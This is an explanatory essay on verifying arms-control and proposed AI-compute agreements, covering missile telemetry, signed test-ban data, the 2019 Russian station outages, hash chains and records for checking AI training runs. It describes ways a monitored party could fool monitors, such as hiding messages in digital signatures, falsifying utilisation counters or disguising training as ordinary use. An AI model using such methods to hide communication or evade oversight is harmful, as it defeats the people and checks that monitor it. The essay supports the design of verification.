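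### Missile telemetry and the key to reading it

START I, the 1991 treaty to cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, required each side to give the other recordings from its own instruments. During a test flight, a missile's sensors measure things like acceleration, temperature and when its stages separate. The missile broadcasts these readings, called telemetry, to receivers on land or at sea (US State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, *New START Treaty and Telemetry*, 2010). These readings help a rival estimate how heavy a load the missile can carry and how many warheads it can release.

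The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (FAS) required the testing state to supply tapes of everything the missile had broadcast within 65 days of every test. If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the other side could complain, and the testing state had 30 days to explain or send new copies. Each side also had to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other acquire it, because the two countries used different machines.

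Even a perfect tape played on the right machine yields only a stream of ones and zeros. Suppose eight of them read 10110100, which is 180 as an ordinary binary number. If the first digit marks a negative number, the value is −52, or −76 under another common convention. If the missile's computer wrote the digits in reverse order, it is 45. An analyst who knows that 180 is correct still has to find out whether it describes acceleration or the temperature of a fuel tank, and in what units. If it describes acceleration, 180 means 45 metres per second squared when each step stands for 0.25 metres per second squared, and 90 when each step stands for 0.5.

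The protocol therefore required "interpretive data", a key for reading the tapes. The first part described the format, including the position of each measurement in the stream, the order of the digits and how negative numbers were written. The second part named the measurements and gave the factors for converting them into physical units. Raw data, including logs from AI training, are useless to the recipient without such a key.

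The two layers also let negotiators control what the tapes revealed. Each side had to name and convert only the measurements needed to work out the missile's acceleration, the separation of its stages and the release of its warheads. The other side had to guess what the many other readings meant. Open Skies protected secrets by limiting what the sensors could record, whereas under START I each side handed over nearly the whole recording but explained only part of it. This protection is weaker, because a rival can keep the tapes for decades and may eventually work out the rest.

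The testing state also had to calculate the missile's acceleration for at least five points in every second of the flight, to within 0.1 metres per second squared where possible. The other side received both these figures and the recording they were based on, so it could repeat the calculation and look for discrepancies.

Encryption would have defeated the purpose of sharing telemetry, so the protocol allowed it in only a few cases. Each side could encrypt telemetry during tests of retired missile types, and in up to two tests a year of one type still in service. Even then, readings from the rocket stages had to be unencrypted. Each side could encrypt only readings from the front section, which carries the warheads, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile.

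These limits also protected each side's ability to intercept the other's signals. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, had recommended exchanging tapes to supplement its own interception of Soviet signals, according to its declassified memo *Telemetry Signal Parameters*. Even an incomplete interception gave the United States something to compare with the Soviet tape.

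START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, kept only a small part of the exchange. The State Department said telemetry was not needed to verify the new treaty, which made the exchange more of a courtesy. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, each side had to leave its broadcasts unencrypted only on launches whose data it intended to consider sharing. On all other launches, it could use any method to keep the other side from reading them. The exchange excluded data from re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads.

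New START also requires less interpretive data than START I did. Its list covers the recording format but omits the conversion factors and the acceleration calculation that START I required. An American analyst could recover the numbers the Russian missile produced, but would have to rely on her own knowledge to convert them into physical measurements.

For one year's exchange, the United States and Russia each agreed to share data on a single launch from 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. An opinion article in The Daily Signal objected that Moscow would probably pick an ageing missile and keep its new ones hidden. The objection is sound, although nobody outside government can easily check what Russia sent. When the monitored state chooses which tests to share, even an authentic recording with a complete key provides no information about the other tests.

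Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired in February 2026.

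## How rivals can trust data from each other's territory

A recording of a missile test is of little use if the testing state has altered it, cut out the revealing part or picked a test that reveals nothing. Any sensor on a rival's territory raises the same three concerns. The data must be complete and authentic, meaning unchanged since they left the sensor. The sensor must also be in the right place, measuring what the agreement restricts. Mathematical methods go a long way towards showing that data are authentic, and they can expose many deletions. Ensuring correct placement still depends on locks, visits and other sensors.

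### A seismometer on foreign soil

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on a problem that a test ban would create. Suppose the United States puts a seismometer in Siberia. Its readings travel home over a line that Soviet engineers can tap, cut or feed with false data. Such a system has to meet three demands:

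- The host, meaning the state on whose soil the sensor stands, must be able to read every message, to be sure that the instrument sends only seismic readings.
- The verifying state must know that the host did not forge or alter the message.
- A third party, such as another member of the treaty, must be able to confirm both.

The older way to protect the line from a sensor is a secret key that the sensor and the verifying state share. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a reading 48 binary digits long. The sensor adds 16 zeros and scrambles all 64 digits with the key. An analyst in the verifying state unscrambles them and checks for the zeros. A forger without the key can only guess, and one in 65,536 possible messages (2<sup>48</sup> out of 2<sup>64</sup>) will unscramble to a reading followed by 16 zeros.

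Encrypting the instrument's messages satisfies the verifying state, but the host can't read them. If the host gets the key in advance, it can read the messages but also forge them. If it gets the key after each message, it can check what the instrument sent, but by then the message has left the country.

A third party needs the key to check a message, but anyone with the key can also forge messages that pass the check. If the United States showed the UN Security Council a recording of a Soviet explosion, Moscow could reply that the Americans had forged it, and nothing in the recording would prove otherwise. Modern shared-key codes have the same defect. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin compare these codes with digital signatures for the tablets that test-ban inspectors would carry. They recommend shared-key codes for bulk readings,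 because the codes are faster, and signatures for critical evidence.

A digital signature uses two keys. The sensor holds a private key that makes signatures, and everyone else gets a public key that can only check them. The host can therefore read each message and check its signature before letting it leave, but cannot forge a signature. Any other state can do the same check.

A sceptical third party will still ask who else has the private key. If the Americans built the sensor and kept a copy, Moscow's objection stands. Simmons addressed this in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) by combining two or more authentication channels in one system. In the Siberian case, an American module and a Soviet module would each authenticate every reading, and recipients would reject any reading that lacked either authentication. Each state would then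 have to trust only the module it supplied, and a forgery would require all the parties to collude.

### Messages hidden in a signature

A host that can read every message may still miss information hidden in the signature. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. A Soviet device would have signed the answer from each silo, because the Soviet Union needed signatures that the United States could not forge.

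Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures, and a dishonest device can hide a secret in its choice among them. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes the simplest trick, which is to keep drawing random numbers until the end of the signature matches the secret. Ten binary digits can number 1,024 silos. A device in silo 613 would try about a thousand random numbers, on average, to get a signature ending in 1001100101, which is 613 in binary. The American host would see a valid signature on the message "missile present", but the Soviet receiver could read the silo number from the signature's last ten digits and know where to aim.

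The device can hide a much longer message if the receiver already has the device's signing key. In the two signature schemes that Simmons analysed in 1985, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

It is unclear how serious this threat was. *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a blog post about the episode, reports that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, thought the trick would work in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. To stop the device from choosing among valid signatures, the two sides can use a method that allows only one for each message, or the host's own equipment can contribute to the random number. The host should also control when messages leave, because a device can signal through timing. Network taps in AI data centres would need similar precautions, since they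 could pick up far more information than whether a silo is full.

### How test-ban stations sign their data

The test ban has far more than two parties, which makes a shared key unsuitable. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, therefore recommended public-key signatures. A second Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, recommended signing the commands sent to stations as well as the data that come back. Without signed commands, someone could impersonate the treaty organization in Vienna and switch off a sensor or change its settings.

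The stations now work roughly as follows. An instrument called a digitiser turns ground motion into numbers, and software packs the numbers into blocks. A small hardware device that holds the private key signs a hash of each block (the same kind of short fingerprint used in hash commitments), and the signature travels with the data. According to Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual*, the guide to one manufacturer's version, anyone with the public key can then confirm that the block came from a specific digitiser.

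The method used to sign the data needs updating over time. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues explain in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that the method the test-ban organisation adopted in 1999 relies on a hash function with known weaknesses and on keys that are now too short. By 2018 the organisation had tried a stronger method at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine, and it planned to switch to it in stages. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since one approved signing device costs €56. Data signed with the old method is a harder problem. Once the old signatures can feasibly be forged, a state can claim that an old recording was faked, unless others stored a copy, or a fingerprint made with a stronger hash function, while the signature was still secure.

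The test ban also differs from Simmons's plan in who controls the equipment. He imagined a verifying state's sensor on a rival's soil, whereas host countries operate the test-ban stations. Station operators generate the signing keys and install the certificates for them, skills covered in CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course scheduled for April 2026. Even if an operator cannot copy a private key out of the hardware, the hardware signs whatever data it receives. The signatures therefore protect the data well between the station and Vienna, but much less well against tampering by the host, which has the most reason to cheat.

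### The stations that went silent

A host can also stop sending data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a rocket test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that four of the test ban's monitoring stations had detected an event at the same time. Russian officials said the test had involved "isotope power sources", while American experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

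Within days, the two Russian radionuclide stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Bilibino and Zalesovo also stopped, according to notes the University of Vienna (2019) kept at the time. Russia hosts seven such stations (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*), so more than half were no longer transmitting.

The Fiji Times reported that the official explanation was "communication and network issues". The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about (Reuters, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*, 2019). Reuters reported that by 20 August at least one of the stations was transmitting again (*Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says*, 2019).

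Many outsiders suspected an order from the government. The head of the test-ban organisation published a simulation in which a plume from the explosion reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August, as Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reported. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, suggested two motives, avoiding alarm at home and hiding the engine's design, which foreign analysts might partly infer from the mix of radioactive atoms. He also passed on a calculation by his colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would fail independently within days of one another. (News reports counted four.)

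The chance that several stations fail in the same week depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the seven stations has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least four fail in the same week is about 1 in 190,000. But if the stations share a data link that breaks down one week in 200, the chance that they all go silent together is at least 1 in 200. The simultaneous silence is therefore good evidence of a common cause, which could have been an order from Moscow or faulty network equipment. The timing and the obvious motive make an order more likely, though they do not prove it.

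A gap proves even less about what the missing data contained. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher quoted by Dawn, said the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding its data. Russia could not have hidden the accident that way, because stations had already detected it. But it might have hidden something about the engine, because a radioactive cloud thins out and decays as it travels, and distant stations may pick up too little to identify its source.

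Stored recordings and air filters could help other states tell a broken link from a cover-up. Anne Pellegrino, another expert on the case, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results. If so, a host with an innocent explanation can hand over the recordings later and let a foreign laboratory measure the filters again. Refusing would considerably weaken its excuse. If the host did cooperate, the other states would still need to know that it had handed over everything.

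### Fingerprints that expose a deletion

If the monitoring hardware signs each record separately, the host can remove one without detection because the signatures on the others remain valid. Numbering the records helps, unless the host can renumber them and get the hardware to sign them again. A stronger method is a hash chain, in which each record's hash, or digital fingerprint, depends on both the record and the previous hash.

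A toy version calculates each day's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the day's reading and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, 50. If Monday's reading is 12, then 50 × 7 + 12 = 362, and Monday's fingerprint is 62.

| Day | Reading | Fingerprint in the true record | Fingerprint after the host deletes Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 62 | 62 |
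| Tuesday | 15 | 49 | 49 |
| Wednesday | 94 | 37 | (deleted) |
| Thursday | 13 | 72 | 56 |

Suppose the station gave the other states Thursday's fingerprint, 72, at the end of that day. If the host later supplies a record without Wednesday's alarming reading of 94, the other states recalculate the chain and get 56 instead of 72. They then know that something is wrong, but they cannot tell what Wednesday's reading was.

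In the toy version, the host could hide its tampering by changing Thursday's reading to 29, which brings the fingerprint back to 72. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find such a substitute. A common kind of fingerprint is 64 letters and digits long, so a station with a broken data link could still dictate one over the telephone every day. Like any hash commitment, the dictated fingerprint would keep the readings secret but stop the host from editing them later without detection.

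The chain protects only records made before the latest fingerprint held by someone outside the host's control. If the host sends no fingerprints, it can rewrite every record. The chain also cannot include readings that the sensor never took. The agreement therefore has to set a schedule, with a record due every hour or every day even when nothing has happened, so that an idle sensor leaves a visible gap in the records.

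### What the sensor was measuring

Simmons described his 1988 scheme as a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a suitable data-gathering system already existed and that anyone who cheated would manipulate the data. It is easier to cheat by changing what the sensor measures.

Suppose a host pipes filtered air into the intake of a radionuclide station. The detector correctly measures a clean sample filter, the hardware signs the result, and the chain of records has no gaps. The record is authentic and complete, but it is not representative, because everyone will read it as a measurement of the air over the region. The signature is still valid because it covers only the numbers, and the host tampered with the air before it reached the station.

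Physical security makes tampering harder. Test-ban equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intrusion, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), and the station reports the state of the switch along with its measurements. Recipients can therefore see when someone opened the door. A seal also reveals intrusion, but it needs no electricity. A typical seal is a loop of wire or optical fibre that passes through a lid and its frame and can't be opened without leaving a mark. Because a seal doesn't keep anyone out, inspectors have to return to check it. They also have to know who handled the equipment before they sealed it.

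The host also has a legitimate reason to open a foreign device, to check that it is safe and does not store or transmit secrets, and it may do this without the other side present. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes this access as a "prime opportunity for tampering". One response is differential fuzz testing, which feeds many varied inputs to two versions of a system and looks for differences in the results. Another, modelled on the choice between two original films under Open Skies, is for the verifying state to bring two identical sensors and let the host choose one to take apart, while the other is sealed immediately.

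None of this would catch the pipe if it ran outside the sealed area. The Sandia presentation relies on geophysics for that, and treats it as the other half of authentication. Analysts watch each station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. Ordinary air always contains natural radioactivity, so a filter that became too clean would look suspicious. The test is even better for seismometers, because waves from large earthquakes reach stations worldwide at predictable times. A host that replaced its seismometer's output with a quiet recording would have to add every such earthquake, with the right timing and strength, before the data were due in Vienna.

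Overlapping sensors work best for large events, which many stations record. A very small explosion might show up clearly only at the nearest station, and if the host has tampered with that station, no other recording will reveal it. Careful violators would keep their tests small for this reason. The treaty stations can at least be checked against stations in other countries, but a tap on a cable inside an AI data centre measures traffic that no sensor outside the building can pick up.

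## What counts as raw data when monitoring AI training and compute

Negotiators of the nuclear test ban could list the signals an explosion produces and choose a sensor for each. An AI data centre produces many more kinds of record, from its electricity bill to the contents of its chips' memory, and an agreement would have to specify which ones countries must share.

What counts as raw data depends on the rule being verified. A limit on how many AI chips a state may own requires little more than an inventory. A limit on training compute requires evidence of what the chips did, and a ban on using AI for fraud or covert propaganda would require evidence of what people asked the models to do.

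*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) survey the options at length. The second paper divides verification into checking that the declared uses of AI chips are true and permitted, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Records made outside a facility mainly help to find undeclared chips. Other states need records from inside the facility to learn what the declared chips did.

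### From the chip market to the chip's memory

Some records are available whether or not the monitored state cooperates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data, large payments, satellite and infrared images, and measurements of the electricity grid. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres needed, other states would have reason to ask where the chips had gone. But a state could buy chips through shell companies, build the data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, or put it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would be harder to notice.

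Images are weaker evidence for monitoring AI than they were under Open Skies, where analysts could count tanks. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may struggle to tell them from other industrial buildings, although the cooling equipment could help. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude that everything a state can collect on its own reveals the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing and power, but is not a reliable guide to what the rival computes. They also assume that developers will be able to train one model across many small sites, which would leave fewer large buildings to look for.

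A chip inventory is more useful. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips in each facility, check their unique identifiers and install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed. They think inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. The count shows the most computing a facility could have done, but not how much it did or for what purpose.

Inside a data center, power meters record how much electricity the chips draw, and counters on the chips record measures such as clock speed and the share of capacity in use. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, and a memory probe copies the contents of a chip's memory at one moment.

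The developer's own files reveal even more. They include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. A checkpoint consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training data and code show how the developer meant to get from one checkpoint to the next, and logs of prompts and outputs show how people used the finished model.

The volumes below are rough calculations for a site with 10,000 chips, eight to a server. They assume a model with 400 billion weights and 11.3 trillion tokens of training text. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

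| Record | What it shows about compliance | What it leaves open | Secrets it exposes | Rough volume | Metadata needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and inventories | The most computing a state could have done with known chips | What the chips did; any hidden chips | Size and location of facilities | 1 MB | Chip models, serial numbers, top speeds, dates |
| Satellite and thermal images | A large, hot building exists | Whether it contains AI chips | Site layout | Tens of MB per image | Time, position, sensor calibration |
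| Power draw | When the chips were busy, and roughly how busy | Type of work; operations per unit of energy | Timing and scale of large projects | 3.5 GB a day, at one reading per chip per second | What each meter covers, chip type, temperature |
| Chip counters | Reported activity of each chip | Whether the software reported honestly; purpose of the work | Efficiency of the developer's methods | 35 GB a day, for ten counters per chip | Exact definition of each counter, software version |
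| Network traffic | Data and instructions moving between machines | Work that stays inside one server | Models, training data and customers' requests | Up to 11 million TB a day | Decryption keys; a list matching traffic to files and tasks |
| Memory contents | What a chip held at one moment | What it did between snapshots | Weights, code and users' data | 800 TB per snapshot | Memory layout, number formats |
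| Model checkpoints | Stages in a model's training | Whether the declared training produced them | The model itself | 0.8 TB each, weights only | Model design, training step, time |
| Training data and code | What the run should have computed | Whether the facility ran it as declared | Datasets and methods | 45 TB | Order of the data, random settings, software versions |
| Prompts and outputs | How people used a model | Training; any use that nobody logged | Users' private, commercial and state secrets | 4 TB per trillion tokens | Model version, random settings, number formats |

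The figure for network traffic assumes a tap on every server, each collecting 100 gigabytes a second. Real traffic would often be lighter, but at that rate a single tap would collect more data in half a second than the whole test-ban network carries in a day. The full traffic would be too much to send to every member state, even if it contained no secrets.

Prompts and outputs are much easier to store. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping them for a month would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them. The problem is confidentiality, since some customers pay for a service because it keeps no logs.

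### Records that need a key

Much of this data cannot be interpreted without a description of how to read it, as with the missile tapes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange. Network traffic is the hardest to interpret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system for rival states, describes a tap on a server that would record a continuous stream of bytes, in which a customer's question is mixed with file transfers, remote logins and other customers' traffic. The monitored state would therefore supply a manifest listing which stretches of traffic contain which files or requests. Analysts should be able to detect a false entry by checking it against the traffic.

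Anyone can read logs of prompts and outputs, but it is harder to confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Developers usually build in some randomness, so to reproduce an answer an analyst needs the random seed, the starting number from which the software generated its random choices. Some models also send each request to whichever of their parts has room, so the answer can depend on which other requests arrived at the same time.

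Rounding is a third source of variation. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions in an order that can vary from run to run. Baker and colleagues think developers could eliminate all these variations by recording the seeds, repeating whole batches of requests together and using whole-number arithmetic. National analysts would be unable to test the logs they receive if an agreement did not also require these details.

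### How raw a record can be

In a data centre, "raw" is a matter of degree because software produces many of the numbers, whereas a seismic station sends on its readings with little further processing.

A utilisation counter gives the share of a chip's capacity in use. Software calculates this figure by counting events inside the chip, averaging them over some period and dividing by a maximum. The monitored state controls that software and could make it report a lower figure. Even an accurate figure can mislead someone who doesn't know how it is defined, because a chip can be busy 95 per cent of the time and still use only 40 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. A digital signature would not reveal either problem.

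Power meter readings are closer to raw data, because both states can inspect the meter and the chips can't run without the electricity it measures. The readings still depend on where the meter is placed. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters may be enough to cover a whole data centre, but analysts then have to subtract the electricity used by the cooling system, network equipment and ordinary processors. A meter on each AI chip avoids the subtraction, though it might require a new component between every chip and its power supply.

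Network traffic is closer still, since it includes the data and instructions that the machines exchange. But *A system overview* points out that a tap on an optical cable needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into ones and zeros. Rivals have no accepted way to prove that such a processor has no hidden functions. Someone must also choose what to keep, because a tap running at 100 gigabytes a second fills a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps to save random samples, process the data immediately, or both. Whoever writes the sampling rule influences which data national analysts receive.

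Checkpoints don't fit on this scale because they are products of the training itself, not measurements of it. They are more like the air filter from a radionuclide station than the detector's reading. Just as a second laboratory can remeasure the filter, a second team with the training code and data can repeat a stretch of training to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

For independent analysis, who controlled the processing of a record and whether another state can redo it with different assumptions matter more than whether the record counts as "raw". Utilisation counters do badly on both criteria, because a state that receives only the counters has to trust its rival's software. They are still tempting to negotiators because they are inexpensive to collect and reveal relatively little.

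### Two estimates from one facility

Suppose the agreement now limits any training run to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the same facility uses all 10,000 chips to train one model for 90 days. The chips could perform at most about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, slightly over the limit.

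Two national data centres that receive the same chip inventory and running times can reach opposite conclusions about a training run if their utilisation assumptions differ modestly. A centre that assumes 35 per cent gets 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and finds no violation, while one that assumes 45 per cent gets 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and finds a clear violation. The run breaks the limit at any utilisation above 38.6 per cent.

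Both assumptions are reasonable. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the quality of the programming. Training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent.

The two centres might agree about what happened but count the operations differently. During training, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, because repeating the arithmetic can be faster than fetching the answer from memory. Engineers distinguish between model operations, which count each calculation once, and hardware operations, which include the repeats. A run with 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> model operations could easily involve 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> hardware operations. If the agreement doesn't specify which to count, more records can't settle the argument. This example assumes that it counts model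 operations.

Power readings are the least intrusive record to add. Analysts can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the energy used by the chips' operations per joule. The two centres' estimates would then differ because of their assumptions about energy efficiency instead of utilisation. Suppose the meters show an average of 600 watts per chip, or about 13 gigawatt-hours in total over the 90 days. An analyst who thinks the chips performed 580 billion operations per joule gets 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while one who thinks they performed 750 billion gets 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

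That might still help, because analysts can measure efficiency by running similar work on similar chips. But efficiency depends on the number format, clock speed, temperature and how often the chips fetch data from memory. Baker and colleagues conclude that even physical measurements provide no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation. Power readings also include the energy used for the repeated calculations, so analysts would have to estimate that energy and subtract it.

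The record that would do most to settle the dispute is the training log, with the checkpoints, code and data needed to test it. A common rule of thumb for training is six model operations per weight per token. If the log describes a model with 400 billion weights and 11.3 trillion tokens of training text, then:

6 × 400 billion × 11.3 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This supports the first centre without any assumption about utilisation, provided that the log is accurate. Analysts can test the log by picking a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and rerunning the declared code on the declared data, starting from the earlier checkpoint, to see whether it produces the later one. If the developer used more data than declared, the result should differ from the later checkpoint.

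The second centre could still object that the facility did more than the log describes. At 45 per cent utilisation, the declared run would have taken only 70 days, leaving 20 days for something else. If the facility used them to continue training the same model in secret, the total would be 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> after all. Baker and colleagues propose a form of accounting that makes this objection precise:

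chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × a high but realistic utilisation)

At a realistic efficiency of 45 per cent, the declared run would use 16.7 million chip-hours. The facility had 21.6 million available, which leaves 4.9 million unaccounted for. But a state whose engineers achieved only 35 per cent would look the same as one that had hidden a second run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could help those engineers become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, though few governments would want to improve a rival's AI training.

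Timing the re-execution is a better test. Suppose the log shows that each training step processed 16 million tokens and took 11 seconds. Analysts run some steps again on the same cluster and time them. If a step again takes 11 seconds, the declared training filled the 90 days and the first centre is right. If it takes 8.5 seconds, the operator has to explain what the chips were doing for the other 2.5 seconds of every step.

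The monitored state could exaggerate its declared compute by submitting deliberately inefficient code, with calculations that the original run never performed, so that the repeat run takes longer. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest such trick to prevent. But the state would have to prepare false code that still reproduces the checkpoints, which is much harder than altering a utilisation counter.

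The dispute therefore has a technical solution, but it depends on the model, the code and the training data, which no leading developer would willingly give a rival. The two centres could share an inventory and power readings fairly freely, as test-ban members share seismic recordings.

### Totals or individual workloads

Researchers disagree about how much detail an agreement should require. Scher and Thiergart focus on limiting the size of training runs, partly because size is a rough indicator of danger that governments already use. They describe two ways to check the limit. A data centre could keep a registry of everything its chips do and let others access its code to repeat parts of that work. Alternatively, monitors could use high-level measurements, such as power draw and the amount of data passing between servers, to tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users'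 questions.

The high-level measurements reveal less, but a state can easily make them misleading. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that slows its training by 20 per cent to make it resemble ordinary use, a slowdown they think a government could accept. To make this harder, an inspector could briefly review the code and record the power draw while the chips are being used to answer questions. Later, the inspector would need only the power readings to check that the pattern had not changed.

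They are more optimistic about restricting what chips can do than about classifying what chips have done. In their proposal, engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A text service needs very little bandwidth. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of 10,000 users would take about 2 megabytes a second in total. To train a large model together, the groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, one full set of updates is about 800 gigabytes, which would take more than four days to send at 2 megabytes a second.

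Monitors could check the communication limit with inspections, cameras and specialised network equipment, without seeing any code. It is an attractive way to limit training because monitors would not need most of the secret records. But it would interfere with services that handle images or video, and developers might find ways to train with less communication.

Baker and colleagues would require much more. Organisations would declare their model weights, training and usage data, code, intermediate results and utilisation, but only through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and the classification of workloads by power draw as supplements, because neither can complete any of the verification tasks alone. Their scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They would check random samples of that work and accept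 that a small fraction of the computing may go unexplained.

*A system overview* goes further, arguing that total training compute, or the split between training and use, is not enough to catch covert development. These figures reveal little about compliance with more detailed rules, such as requiring approval for each AI system before use or banning specific purposes. The hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work, since the chips, the model and the power draw could all look normal. The draft therefore calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass, the single calculation in which a model turns an input into its next output. A 500-word answer typically takes hundreds of forward passes.

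The evidence would mainly be the tokens going into and out of the model. Two slightly different models can produce the same text, so the draft also suggests recording compressed traces of the calculations in between. The monitored state would keep these records and share only hash commitments until someone asked to check a sample. The author seems unsure whether the requirement is realistic and asks readers whether it is "trying too much".

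A total is probably enough to check a limit on training compute. In the example, analysts could work out how much work went into one very large run without reading anyone's prompts. But the example also shows that a total is only as reliable as the records behind it. For this kind of rule, the middle position is the most convincing, with detailed evidence for large training runs and sampled checks on the rest. If governments want to ban particular uses of AI, totals won't help them, and they will need something like the evidence that *A system overview* describes.

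Even for a compute limit, coarse evidence will become less useful over time. If 5 per cent of the chip-hours in the example went unexplained, they would be enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a sixth of the 10<sup>25</sup> that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. A hidden run of that size will matter more as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. An agreement that starts with totals may therefore need finer records later, when the companies involved have more to lose by sharing them.

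Detailed evidence is also easier to collect for the use of models than for training. According to *A system overview*, a few hundred chips can answer questions on their own, so taps need to cover only the cables leading in and out of that group. Training connects many more chips, which constantly exchange updates, so taps would have to go around the entire cluster or handle the much faster links within it. Baker and colleagues think that the most thorough version, with a tap on every chip's connections, would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced equipment. They also consider it an unsolved problem to prove from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

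Engineers have started testing some of these methods on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-execution on a single rack of Nvidia servers. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. Amodo gives three examples of claims a state might want to prove: that certain chips are not training anything, that they run a specific model which has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. Each would require different records, and Amodo is asking governments and AI companies which claims matter most.

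## Why states will not hand over raw AI data

A state loses very little by sharing its seismograms with every government. Foreign stations record a large explosion anyway, and a record of ground motion does not help anyone build a bomb. Because the treaty bans all nuclear explosions, a host state has no permitted ones to keep private. Radionuclide readings can be more sensitive, which may be why Russian stations stopped transmitting after the Nyonoksa accident.

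A training log stays inside the developer's facility unless someone sends it out. It shows how the developer trained its model, and a rival could use the accompanying checkpoints the day it received them. Under the nuclear test ban treaty's data-sharing rules, the log would go to more than 180 governments, and a leak from any one of them could expose it.

### What inspections give away

Governments faced this problem long before AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. The paper models two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much else that the watching state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

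Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors detect a round that has not succeeded. S is the most the cheat can lose if the deal collapses, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. (A success reveals itself, so it always ends the deal.)

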